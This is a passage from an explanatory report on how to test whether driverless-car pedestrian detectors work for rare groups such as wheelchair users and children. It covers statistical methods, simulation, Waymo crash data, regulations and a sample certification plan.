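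A tester of pedestrian detectors would struggle to show this similarity for wheelchair users. Biology gives doctors a reason to expect adults and children to respond similarly to a drug, but there is no comparable reason to expect a detector to recognise a seated person in a wheelchair as reliably as someone walking. Evidence from photographs suggests that detectors recognise children less reliably than adults, so a prior based on adults would be too optimistic for children.

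A wrong assumption harms the people in the unusual group. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with simulated trials of 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups, comparing raw estimates with pooled ones. In subgroups where the drug worked about as well as average, pooling reduced the typical error by about a third. Where the drug's effect differed from the average, the error hardly changed, and intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so 89% of the time on average and 78% in the worst case. Wolbers and colleagues recommend their method for traits that researchers have no prior reason to think matter, which excludes age and wheelchair use in a pedestrian test.

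They also applied pooling to a real trial of two lymphoma treatments. Patients in the lowest-risk category did slightly worse on the new treatment, with a hazard ratio of 1.17 (values below 1 favour the new treatment). Pooling changed this to 0.74, an apparent benefit. The new figure could well be closer to the truth, since very few patients in that category had relapsed or died, but it is based mostly on data from patients in other categories.

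Pooling data across groups can help a tester decide which group to examine next, even though it understates how badly the detector performs in that group. When a simulated drug failed in exactly one subgroup, Wolbers and colleagues' preferred pooling method ranked that subgroup worst 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the raw estimates. Raw estimates for small groups vary so much that a group in which the drug works often looks worst by chance.

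Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models may give more accurate estimates for small groups, but argue that these models don't allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. The example of the strong prior supports their argument, because the tester applied the same 0.1% limit to wheelchair users as to everyone else but required far less evidence that the detector met it.

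### Simulated pedestrians

A simulator can put any pedestrian on any street as often as the tester likes. It can also change one trait and leave everything else the same, which is impossible with photographs of real people.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, by Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, shows why simulation is attractive. They first tested the DETR detector on real photographs, where it detected light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, the result reversed. They then filled a virtual town in Carla, a widely used driving simulator, with copies of one digital pedestrian at a time, in five levels of fog.

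The detector found small digital pedestrians, which represented children, less often than larger ones. The table shows the largest difference in average recall between any two pedestrians of different sizes or sexes. Average recall is the share of pedestrians found, averaged over several standards for how accurately the detector's boxes must fit them.

| Fog | Largest gap by body size | Largest gap by sex |
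|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 25% | 7.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 5.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 75% | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 100% | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |

The smaller gaps between groups in fog are not reassuring, because the detector found fewer people in every group. When a detector misses nearly everyone, its detection rates can't differ much between groups.

Skin tone made little difference in the simulator, but this is weak evidence. Pathiraja and colleagues had only one digital pedestrian for each skin-tone category, and nearly all of Carla's figures show skin only on their faces and hands. Each experiment used about 1,000 images, but many images of one figure provide little evidence about other people with the same skin tone. Similarly, a million images of a single digital wheelchair would provide little evidence about other wheelchairs.

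DETR's average recall was also much lower in the Carla simulator, at roughly 4% to 12%, than on the real images, where it was around 80%. This shows that a miss rate from a simulator can be very different from one on real images, but it doesn't measure the simulator's realism, because many of the simulated pedestrians may simply have been far away. Pathiraja and colleagues also noticed a fault in Carla's weather, where making the sky cloudier darkened the sky but brightened the scene.

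Software that generates images could instead add wheelchair users to real street photographs. The backgrounds would be realistic, but the people might not be. A generator that learned from few pictures of wheelchairs will probably draw the common types and leave out the unusual ones, which a detector is most likely to miss. If the developer also trains the detector on images from the same generator, the detector may learn to recognise the generator's style, and the test results will then overstate how well it detects real wheelchair users.

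A tester can check whether simulated misses predict real ones by recording real encounters and recreating each of them in the simulator. Overall agreement is a poor measure because, if the real miss rate is 0.02%, a useless simulator in which the detector never misses anyone will still agree with reality 99.98% of the time. The tester has to look at the misses themselves, and there will be almost none in ordinary conditions. Testing in harder conditions, where misses are common, would provide more of them, but a simulator that predicts misses in thick fog may not predict them on a clear evening.

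### Correcting a simulator with real encounters

Matched encounters can also correct the simulator's errors. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements:

corrected rate = miss rate in all simulations + (real misses − simulated misses) / matched encounters

Suppose a detector misses 2.5% of people in 100,000 simulated encounters. The tester also has 1,000 real encounters, each recreated in the simulator. The detector misses 20 people in the real encounters and 22 in the recreations, so the simulated miss rate is 0.2 percentage points too high on these encounters. Subtracting that from 2.5% gives a corrected rate of 2.3%. This works only if the 100,000 simulated encounters have the same mix of people and conditions as the real ones.

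The method protects the tester from a biased simulator, but the gain in precision depends on how many of the same encounters the AI misses in both simulation and reality. If 18 of the misses coincide, the result is about as precise as one from 3,100 real encounters alone. If only 12 coincide, it is as precise as one from about 1,070, so the simulator has added almost nothing.

Very low miss rates are harder. The usual version of the method relies on the normal distribution, which is unsafe when the tester expects one miss or none. She can use exact bounds instead, because every real miss either also occurs in the simulation or doesn't:

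real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of real misses that the simulator fails to reproduce

Suppose the detector misses nobody in ten million simulated encounters. The tester still has to show that real misses the simulator fails to reproduce occur in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. This takes 2,995 matched real encounters without a miss, the same number she would need without a simulator.

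A good simulator can still help a good detector pass. In the running example, the detector misses 0.02% of people. Suppose it misses the same percentage in simulation, and the simulator reproduces three-quarters of the real misses. Ten million simulated encounters will show with 99.9% confidence that the simulated miss rate is below 0.025%, which leaves 0.075% for real misses that the simulator fails to reproduce. The tester then needs about 4,020 real encounters with no such misses, and the detector has an 82% chance of passing. Without the simulator, it has a 75% chance with 4,742 encounters and an 87% chance with 6,294. The reduction in real encounters is worthwhile, but the tester still needs thousands of them and has to recreate each one digitally.

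### When borrowed evidence can support a certificate

The arithmetic suggests that borrowed evidence can count towards a certificate if the tester has used real encounters with members of the group to set a maximum for the error in the borrowed miss rate, and if that rate plus the maximum error is below the safety limit. Otherwise, the evidence should only help the tester decide what to test next.

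The rule is strict because the detector may be excellent for nineteen groups and unsafe for the twentieth. The tester can use fewer than 2,995 encounters with wheelchair users only by assuming that the detector works as well for them as for some other group, and the test was meant to check that assumption.

Staged encounters can satisfy the rule because they are real encounters with the right people, as long as detection is no easier at the test site than on the street. A simulator can satisfy it with several thousand matched encounters. Partial pooling can't satisfy it for a group with 50 members in the data, but it can help testers choose which conditions to test. If pooled results suggest that the detector is weak on wheelchair users, and simulations suggest that it is weakest when they cross at dusk, the tester should stage more of those crossings.

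## Can crash records supply the missing evidence?

Crash records can't yet show that driverless taxis are safe for each group of people. The taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles in American cities, and they injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. But deaths are too rare to compare by group, and the published injury totals aren't broken down by group.

### How many miles would it take?

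In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the reasoning of the zero-miss plan to miles instead of encounters. In 2013 American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

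Even that assumes that the cars kill nobody. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a developer would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the developer would need only 3.9 million miles if the cars injured nobody, and 161 million if their injury rate were 20% below the human rate.

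The same calculation can be done for one group. Of the 7,080 pedestrians killed in the United States in 2024, 172 were aged 14 or under, according to NHTSA's *Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal road-safety regulator. The total distance driven that year was 3,294,031 million miles, a figure that appears in both NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) and the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). Dividing miles by deaths gives the average distance between deaths, and multiplying by 2.9957 (the "three" in the rule of three) gives the distance a fleet must cover without one:

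3,294,031 million / 172 = 19,151 million miles per death

19,151 million × 2.9957 = 57,372 million miles

| Deaths in 2024 | Number | Miles per death | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road users | 39,254 | 84 million | 251 million |
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 465 million | 1.4 billion |
| Pedestrians aged 14 or under | 172 | 19.2 billion | 57.4 billion |

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported earlier in 2026 that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 57.4 billion miles would take about 275 years. The required distance also grows as the group gets rarer. If 1% of the pedestrians killed used wheelchairs (an invented figure), the fleet would need to drive 139 billion miles. A test that counts encounters, by contrast, needs the same number of encounters for every group.

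The national average is a crude benchmark for a city taxi because it includes motorways, which have hardly any pedestrians. Based on Waymo's benchmark without its allowance for unreported crashes, human drivers injure pedestrians about 11 times as often per mile in the places where Waymo operates as they do nationally. If child deaths were also 11 times as frequent there, about 5.4 billion miles would be enough, which would still take Waymo about 26 years. That estimate is probably too low, because city traffic is slower and a smaller share of its collisions are fatal.

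### What driverless cars have shown so far

The evidence on injuries is already strong. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were involved in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 93 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The company's summary gives no confidence interval for pedestrians, but an exact calculation for seven events puts the reduction between 84% and 97%, if the human figure is correct.

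Waymo estimates that figure by raising the number of police-reported human crashes to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, then weighting the result towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction would still be 89%. Any error in the estimate would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

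*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of this analysis, covered 56.7 million miles and also found significantly fewer pedestrian injury crashes. Several of these researchers work for Waymo, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did one, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75%, not including the uncertainty about which crashes a person would have reported.

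Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not how far they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for all companies with the mix for human drivers. That can show whether an unusual share of a company's crashes involve, say, turning across traffic, but not how often its cars crash.

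### Who was hit?

Waymo divides its results by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the age, disability or skin tone of the people injured. Even with a 93% overall reduction, the same published total could include very different results for one group. Suppose children account for 10% (another invented figure) of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers, or about nine. If all seven of Waymo's crashes injured children, the data would be compatible with no improvement for children. If only one did, the improvement for children would be large and statistically significant.

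A group has to account for at least 3.2% of the 93 expected crashes, or three crashes, before a perfect record would show that Waymo's cars injure its members less often than human drivers do. Children might well reach that threshold, so a comparison for them may already be possible if someone records their ages. Wheelchair users probably would not reach it for many years.

The federal crash form is a poor source of this evidence. It records the severity of the worst injury in a crash but not how many people had injuries of each severity. It shows that a pedestrian was involved but has no standard field for age, disability or skin tone, although the written description may mention a child. Police reports usually include age and sex, and NHTSA's *Pedestrians* gives national totals of people killed and injured by age group, so researchers could construct a human-driver benchmark for children.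 Federal records of fatal crashes also include race and a code for wheelchair use, but none of these sources records skin tone.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the police data. If a wheelchair user swerved to avoid the car and tipped over, the injury would not count.

Even if crash records showed who was hit, they wouldn't show how many members of the group the cars met. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study on Waymo's website, reports that human crash rates on city streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m. Few children are outside at those hours, so a taxi that does much of its driving at night could injure few children per mile and still be dangerous to those it meets. A robotaxi company can measure this more easily than other researchers because its cars record their surroundings. It could count encounters with children as well as miles,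 provided the labels don't depend on what the detector found at the time.

An individual crash can reveal a fault but provides very little evidence of how often it occurs. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Investigators can establish when the software detected the child and when the car braked, much as the NTSB did after the Uber crash in Tempe. But they can't estimate an injury rate for children from one collision without knowing how many other children ran in front of these cars.

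### Near misses and hard braking

Because injuries are rare, researchers often count warning signs instead, such as hard braking or a car and a pedestrian coming within a second or two of colliding. Statisticians call these surrogate events because they stand in for injuries. If there are 1,000 surrogate events for every injury, a fleet that would need years to record enough injuries can record enough surrogate events in days.

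A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome it stands in for. In the late 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. But in a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

Counts of hard braking could mislead a tester in a similar way. A car brakes hard when it detects someone late, but it doesn't brake at all for a wheelchair user it never detects, so a detector that got worse at finding wheelchair users could produce fewer hard stops. The count would also fall if the developer made the brakes gentler, whether or not the car became safer.

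The distance between the car and the person is a better measure, but people may disagree about what counts as a near miss. In August 2026 a two-year-old girl fell on a crossing in San Francisco in front of a Waymo taxi. Her father says the car had begun to move into the junction and stopped about 13 feet away after he stepped between it and the girl (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Waymo says the car had already stopped and its sensors had detected them. To classify such events consistently, a tester needs a written definition of a near miss to apply to the car's recordings.

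She also needs to know how many injuries to expect per near miss, which may differ between groups. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 leads to an injury for adults and one in 200 for children, who are less able to get out of the way. A car that has equally many near misses with each group would then injure five times as many children as adults. Estimating a group's ratio of injuries to near misses to within 20% takes about 96 injuries in that group, according to a formula in Kalra and Paddock, and Waymo has had seven pedestrian injury crashes in total. Crash records from human-driven cars could provide enough injuries, but the ratio might be different for software that brakes faster than people do and makes different mistakes.

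Until someone has done that work for a group, near misses are best used to find problems. A cluster of near misses with wheelchair users at one junction is a good reason to investigate, but a low count isn't grounds for certifying that the system is safe for them.

### Checking the results again and again

A regulator could approve a system on limited evidence and watch how it performs. But each extra look at the data with an ordinary 5% test adds to the risk of a false alarm, as it does in drug trials. For a system exactly on the boundary, 100 looks, roughly one a week for two years, raise that risk to about 37%. If the monitoring never ends, a false alarm is eventually certain. Alpha spending controls this risk when the tester can plan how much data to collect, but a fleet may stay on the road indefinitely.

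Betting-based tests remove the need for a schedule. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the detector in the running example is worse than its limit of 0.1%. Whenever the detector misses someone, the gambler's money triples. Whenever it detects someone, the money shrinks by 0.2%. If the miss rate is exactly at the limit, the bet is fair, because on average each encounter multiplies the money by

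0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998 = 1

If the miss rate is below the limit, the gambler loses money on average. The tester raises an alarm if the gambler ever reaches £20. If a detector within the limit had more than a 5% chance of triggering this alarm, the gambler could stop on reaching £20 and have more than the starting £1 on average (20 × 5% = 1), which is impossible in a fair or unfavourable game. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often or long the tester looks. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939.

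The price is that she needs more misses to raise an alarm than she would with a single test planned for that moment.

| Encounters so far | Misses needed, one planned test | Misses needed, betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 7 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 21 |

This bet works best when the detector misses 0.3% of people, and detecting that failure rate then takes about 2,600 encounters on average. The tester can choose other stakes, or change them as results come in, as long as she sets each bet before seeing the encounter it applies to.

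A confidence sequence extends the idea from one limit to every possible miss rate. The tester runs a separate bet against each rate and discards a rate once the gambler betting against it has £20. The remaining rates form a confidence interval, and there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate will stay inside it for as long as she keeps watching. With no misses, an ordinary upper bound falls below 0.1% after 2,995 encounters. A confidence sequence designed for a detector with a true rate of 0.02% takes about 3,740, which seems a modest increase for being able to check the results at any time.

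These methods still need data from the group. At the rates assumed earlier, a fleet of 100 cars meets about five wheelchair users a day. It would take about 17 months to catch a detector that misses 0.3% of them, and by then the detector would have missed about eight people. With 10,000 cars, it would take about five days, but the detector would have missed the same number of people. Monitoring can limit the harm from approving an unsafe system, but it detects the problem only after the system has put people in danger.

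Human reviewers, or slower and more accurate software, also have to search the recordings for people the car's software never detected, because the car's log has no entry for them. Reviewers who look only at collisions and hard stops will overlook most of the misses that matter here.

### When the software changes

Developers update their software often, so crash records partly reflect versions no longer on the road. Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles since the service began because, it says, splitting them by release would reduce statistical power. It adds that most of these miles are recent because the fleet has grown so quickly. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but it can hide a fault in the latest release.

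If an update tripled the rate at which Waymo's cars injure pedestrians, the company should expect 1.5 pedestrian injury crashes over the next 20 million miles instead of 0.5, with a 21% chance of none. Driving those miles would take about five weeks at the pace reported earlier in 2026. One or two extra crashes would hardly change a record of seven in 271 million miles, and the effect on the total would be even smaller if the update affected only wheelchair users.

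Recordings can preserve some of the evidence about detection. If a tester has recordings of thousands of encounters with wheelchair users and has withheld them from the developer, she can run each new detector on them and count its misses. She can't do the same with crash records. A new version of the driving system might have slowed down earlier or taken another lane, so nobody knows whether it would have hit the same people.

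Old miles still have some value as evidence, however. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. The researcher argues that nobody would build one without extensive precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The researcher and colleagues have extended this approach to changes in the car or in how people use it. But the researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

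For a rare group, that prior confidence is the weakest part of the argument. A company may have good engineering reasons to believe that an update to its route planning does not affect how well its vehicles detect wheelchair users, so earlier evidence about detection could still count. It has no such reason if it has retrained the detector. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that doing so can narrow one gap and widen another, so the tester should restart the count of encounters for every group after retraining.

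## What would a sufficient test plan contain, and do present rules ask for it?

As of December 2026, none of the main American, British, EU or UN vehicle rules requires a manufacturer to show that its system works for each group of pedestrians. The American standard for automatic braking requires physical tests with only two dummies, an average-sized man and a child. The UN's new regulation on driverless vehicles requires manufacturers to give a reasoned argument but lets them choose much of the evidence. A plan that could support a certificate for all twenty groups in the running example would need about 237,000 encounters, or about 130,000 if some people count towards several groups.

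### Two dummies and twelve tests

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can then test them. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created FMVSS 127, a standard for cars and light trucks built from September 2029. The legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, describes twelve combinations of pedestrian movement and lighting.

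| What the dummy does | Dummy | Car's speed (km/h) | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right, a quarter of the way across the car's front | Adult | 10–60 | Day |
| Crosses from the right, halfway across | Adult | 10–60 | Day, low beam, high beam |
| Crosses quickly from the left, halfway across | Adult | 10–60 | Day |
| Crosses from behind two parked cars | Child | 10–50 | Day |
| Stands still in the car's path | Adult | 10–55 | Day, low beam, high beam |
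| Walks ahead of the car | Adult | 10–65 | Day, low beam, high beam |

The child dummy represents a six- or seven-year-old and appears in one of the twelve tests, which takes place in daylight. NHTSA left out a night-time version because children rarely run out from behind parked cars after dark. But Li and colleagues found that detectors miss children even more often at night, and a child can also cross a dark road where no cars are parked.

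Under NHTSA's standard, a car passes a run only if it doesn't touch the dummy, but the standard doesn't set the number of runs. Several manufacturers and suppliers wanted a car to pass the test if it succeeded in five runs out of seven, as in NHTSA's consumer ratings at the time. NHTSA refused because it thought a mature system should pass every time. Whether requiring a pass on every run is stricter than five out of seven depends on how many runs the agency makes.

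| Share of runs in which the car hits the dummy | Passes one run | Passes five of seven | Passes five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97% | 59% |
| 30% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 23% | 3% |

A car that hits the dummy half the time is about twice as likely to pass a single run as to pass the five-of-seven test. In one of NHTSA's night-time tests, a 2023 Toyota Corolla avoided the dummy twice and hit it three times, at about 5 km/h or less. It could easily have passed a single-run test.

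For its own research, NHTSA typically made five runs for each combination of movement, speed and lighting. Five perfect runs give a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the failure rate, and one perfect run gives a bound of 95%. Five perfect runs of each of the twelve tests, 60 in total, would give a bound of 4.9%. That is almost fifty times the limit in the running example, and it combines results from different tests, such as those with a child in daylight and a man at night.

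The standard probably does more for safety than these bounds suggest. A manufacturer has to certify that its car would pass at any speed in the permitted range. If NHTSA made 60 runs, a car that hits the dummy 1% of the time would have a 45% chance of failing at least once, while a car that hits it 0.1% of the time would have a 6% chance. A careful manufacturer therefore has good reason to run many more tests than the agency. But the standard doesn't require it to report the results by group, and it can do all its testing with the same two dummies.

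The American Foundation for the Blind asked NHTSA for dummies that better represented women, short adults and people with disabilities, and others suggested including wheelchairs, walking frames and canes. The agency replied that dummies with mobility aids needed more research and development. It also knew of no standard for a dummy representing a small adult woman, and no consumer testing programme that used one.

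The dummies' skin can be any colour from very light to very dark, but the standard doesn't require a test for each shade. Their clothes are always a black shirt and blue trousers. When people asked for more variety, the agency answered that they had not provided data showing that existing systems fail to detect a wide range of skin tones. This puts the burden of proof on the people the systems might miss, while a certificate would require the manufacturer to provide the proof.

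NHTSA has also proposed a test of whether reversing cars brake for pedestrians, which includes a dummy of a two-year-old. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars*, a car would have to pass one trial in each of 20 conditions to earn a check mark on the agency's website. Adding a smaller child is a clear improvement, but 20 perfect trials only give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. A car that hits the dummy one time in twenty would still have a 36% chance of earning the check mark.

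### Rules that ask for an argument

Driverless cars face too many situations to cover with a short list of track tests, so the newer rules rely on a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. A UN forum approved the first global rules of this kind on 24 June 2026. They set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026).

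The part that will lead to formal approvals, UN Regulation No. 185, is legally still a draft. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. It covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The United States isn't a party to the agreement.

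Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a regulation based on a safety case and a company system for managing safety. A parallel set of UN rules requires simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer could include evidence on each of twenty groups in its safety case, or it could rely on results for the average pedestrian. The choice will depend largely on what the approving authority accepts. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

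Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also leaves the detail to a later statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. A manufacturer could meet both aims on average while its cars became more dangerous for wheelchair users.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report results by group. Developers of "high-risk" AI must use representative data, achieve appropriate accuracy and, where appropriate, tell users how the system performs for specific groups. These duties don't apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Even then, the reporting duty covers people on whom the system is intended to be used, and a carmaker might argue that this doesn't include someone crossing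 the road.

Two voluntary standards help developers write a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including how to choose and check data. UL 4600, an American standard, lists what the safety case for an autonomous product must address. Neither sets a number of encounters for each group.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, runs physical tests with adult and child dummies. It awards points but can't stop a car from being sold. If it ran the child dummy test 100 times and the car avoided the dummy every time, the upper bound on the car's failure rate would still be 3%.

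| Rule | Pedestrians tested | Number of runs | Standard to meet | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US braking standard | Man and child dummies | Not fixed | No contact in any run | No duty to report |
| Euro NCAP | Adult and child dummies | Varies by scenario | Points towards a rating | Adult and child scenarios only |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (draft) | Depends on the safety case | Depends on the safety case | No unreasonable risk | Depends on the safety case |
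| British Act | Not fixed | Not fixed | At least as safe as careful, competent drivers | No duty in the Act |
| EU AI Act | Not fixed | Not fixed | Appropriate accuracy | Where appropriate, but not directly for cars |

Physical tests and safety cases have opposite weaknesses. When NHTSA considered asking manufacturers to document how they prevent unnecessary braking, the carmaker FCA objected that a standard should cover only how a vehicle performs at a test site. Consumer Reports and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, thought documents should supplement tests rather than replace them. That approach would also suit pedestrian groups. The developer should explain in the safety case why it chose its groups and limit, and a test with a fixed sample size should determine whether the detector meets that limit.

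### A plan for the running example

The tester begins by naming the groups. One way to get twenty is to take five traits and divide each into four.

| Trait | Groups |
|---|---|
| Age | Under 8; 8–14; 15–64; 65 and over |
| Sex and light | Female by day; female at night; male by day; male at night |
| Skin tone on the Monk scale | 1–3; 4–5; 6–7; 8–10 |
| Mobility | No aid; cane, crutches or walking frame; manual wheelchair; powered wheelchair or scooter |
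| Clothing | Mostly light; mostly dark; reflective workwear; long clothes that hide the legs |

Earlier tests found problems with children, women at night, hidden legs and reflective clothing. The list also includes skin tone because the evidence on it is mixed, and wheelchair users because there is very little evidence on them.

The rest of the plan can fit on a page, which the tester dates and gives to the regulator before anyone sees the test data:

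1. The claim is that this version of the detector misses no more than 0.1% of encounters in each of the twenty groups, on the types of road and in the weather where the car will operate.
2. An encounter is one approach to one person. It counts as a miss if the detector doesn't find the person in time for the car to brake.
3. The tester collects 11,840 independent encounters for each group, with lighting, distances and traffic at least as difficult as on the street.
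4. Volunteers describe themselves, or annotators label people from close-up recordings, without seeing what the detector found.
5. An outside organisation keeps the recordings sealed, runs the detector on them and counts the misses.
6. The detector earns the certificate if it has six or fewer misses in every group. One group with seven is enough to refuse it.
7. The outside organisation publishes the encounters, misses and upper bound for every group, whether the detector passes or fails.

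The plan needs no correction for multiple groups, and the detector in the running example has an 80% chance of passing. The plan should also separately test whether the car gives way after a detection.

If the developer wants a second chance with a new version, the plan has to allow for it from the start. The tester could use 4% of the permitted 5% risk on the first attempt, which raises the requirement from 11,840 to about 12,240 encounters per group and lowers the detector's chance of passing to 77%. A second attempt would use the remaining 1% and need about 17,400 new encounters per group, with eight misses allowed.

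### Where the limit should come from

A real plan would have to justify the 0.1% limit, and a comparison with human drivers shows how hard that is.

American drivers injured about 76,000 pedestrians in 2019, according to NHTSA, or roughly one per 43 million miles at the 2024 level of traffic. Suppose a car encounters one pedestrian every three miles (an invented figure). Human drivers would then injure one pedestrian per 14.4 million encounters. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would miss 14,400 over the same number of encounters, so the car would match human drivers only if no more than one of those misses led to an injury.

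This might be realistic if nearly all the encounters are with people who stay on the pavement, but it can't be if they are with people stepping into the road. A limit of 0.1% would be far too lenient for people in the car's path, so the regulator should decide which encounters count before it sets a limit.

The plan should also compare the car's risk to each group with the risk that human drivers pose to the same group. If human drivers often overlook wheelchair users, a car might exceed the general risk limit for wheelchair users and still make them safer than they are now. That would be a reason to let it operate conditionally while the developer improves it. It wouldn't justify a permanently weaker limit, which would make wheelchair users accept more risk merely because drivers already treat them worse.

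### Sharing encounters between groups

Testing twenty groups with 11,840 encounters each would take 236,800 encounters if each person counted for only one group. But every person in the plan belongs to one group for each trait, so a 70-year-old woman with medium skin and a dark coat who uses a cane could count for five groups at once. If every encounter counted for five groups and the groups filled evenly, the test would need only 47,360 encounters, or four times 11,840.

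This would produce a sample in which three-quarters of the women use a mobility aid and half are under 15. A low miss rate among them would be weak evidence of a low miss rate for women on an ordinary street. Reweighting would help, but the result would then depend mostly on the few typical women in the sample.

A reasonable compromise is to test seven groups separately: the two youngest age groups, the three groups with mobility aids, people in reflective workwear and people whose clothes hide their legs. The other thirteen groups can share 47,360 encounters with older teenagers and adults. The total is then 7 × 11,840 + 47,360, or 130,240 encounters. The tester can choose some of the separately tested people at random, before seeing any results, and count them in their usual proportions among women, men and each skin tone.

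| Plan | Encounters per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every encounter counts for five groups | 11,840 | 47,000 |
| Seven separate groups, thirteen that share | 11,840 | 130,000 |
| No sharing | 11,840 | 237,000 |
| No sharing, limit of 0.05% | 55,800 | 1.1 million |
| No sharing, limit of 0.01% | 118,400 | 2.4 million |

Sharing doesn't reduce the detector's chance of passing. It may raise it slightly, because groups that share encounters tend to pass or fail together.

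A stricter limit adds many more encounters to the test than sharing can save. If the regulator halves the limit to 0.05% and the detector still misses 0.02%, the number of encounters rises almost fivefold, because the detector's miss rate is now much closer to the limit. The last row assumes a better detector, with a miss rate of 0.002%, because the present one would fail a limit of 0.01% no matter how long the test.

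### When one group fails

Suppose the detector passes the test for nineteen groups but fails it for manual wheelchair users, missing nine of them when the plan allows six misses. The developer will ask for a certificate that covers everyone else. The tester can issue one only if the plan already specified how to do so.

Hochberg's method is a suitable rule if the groups share no encounters. The more groups the certificate leaves out, the fewer misses it allows in the rest.

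| Groups left off the certificate | Most misses allowed in each remaining group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2–4 | 4 |
| 5–18 | 3 |
| 19 | 2 |

If the certificate leaves out wheelchair users, each of the other nineteen groups can have at most five misses. If one of those groups has six, the certificate must leave it out too, and the remaining eighteen can have at most four each. A detector that misses 0.02% of people other than wheelchair users has a 52% chance of being certified for all nineteen groups. The chance that the certificate covers any unsafe group is at most 5%. If groups share encounters, Holm's method is the safer choice.

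If the developer admits beforehand that it hasn't tested one of the twenty groups, the tester can run the original plan on the other nineteen, allowing six misses in each, and name the twentieth as untested. The detector then has an 81% chance of passing. A developer can't use this option to drop a group after seeing the results.

Disclosing that a system hasn't been shown to work for a group is much better than hiding it, but it does little for that group. A doctor can choose another treatment if a drug's label names patients for whom nobody has shown that it works, but a wheelchair user has no such control over which cars come down the street. A conditional certificate therefore needs conditions that lower the risk for the group missing from the evidence.

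One condition could be a weaker interim limit. About 299 encounters without a miss would show that the miss rate is below 1%, and the detector in the running example would have a 94% chance of completing them without a miss. The regulator could then restrict the car to low speeds, which would give it more time to detect people and would make collisions less severe. The regulator could also keep the car away from places such as rehabilitation hospitals, or require a human driver there. The company should have to report every near miss with a member of the group.

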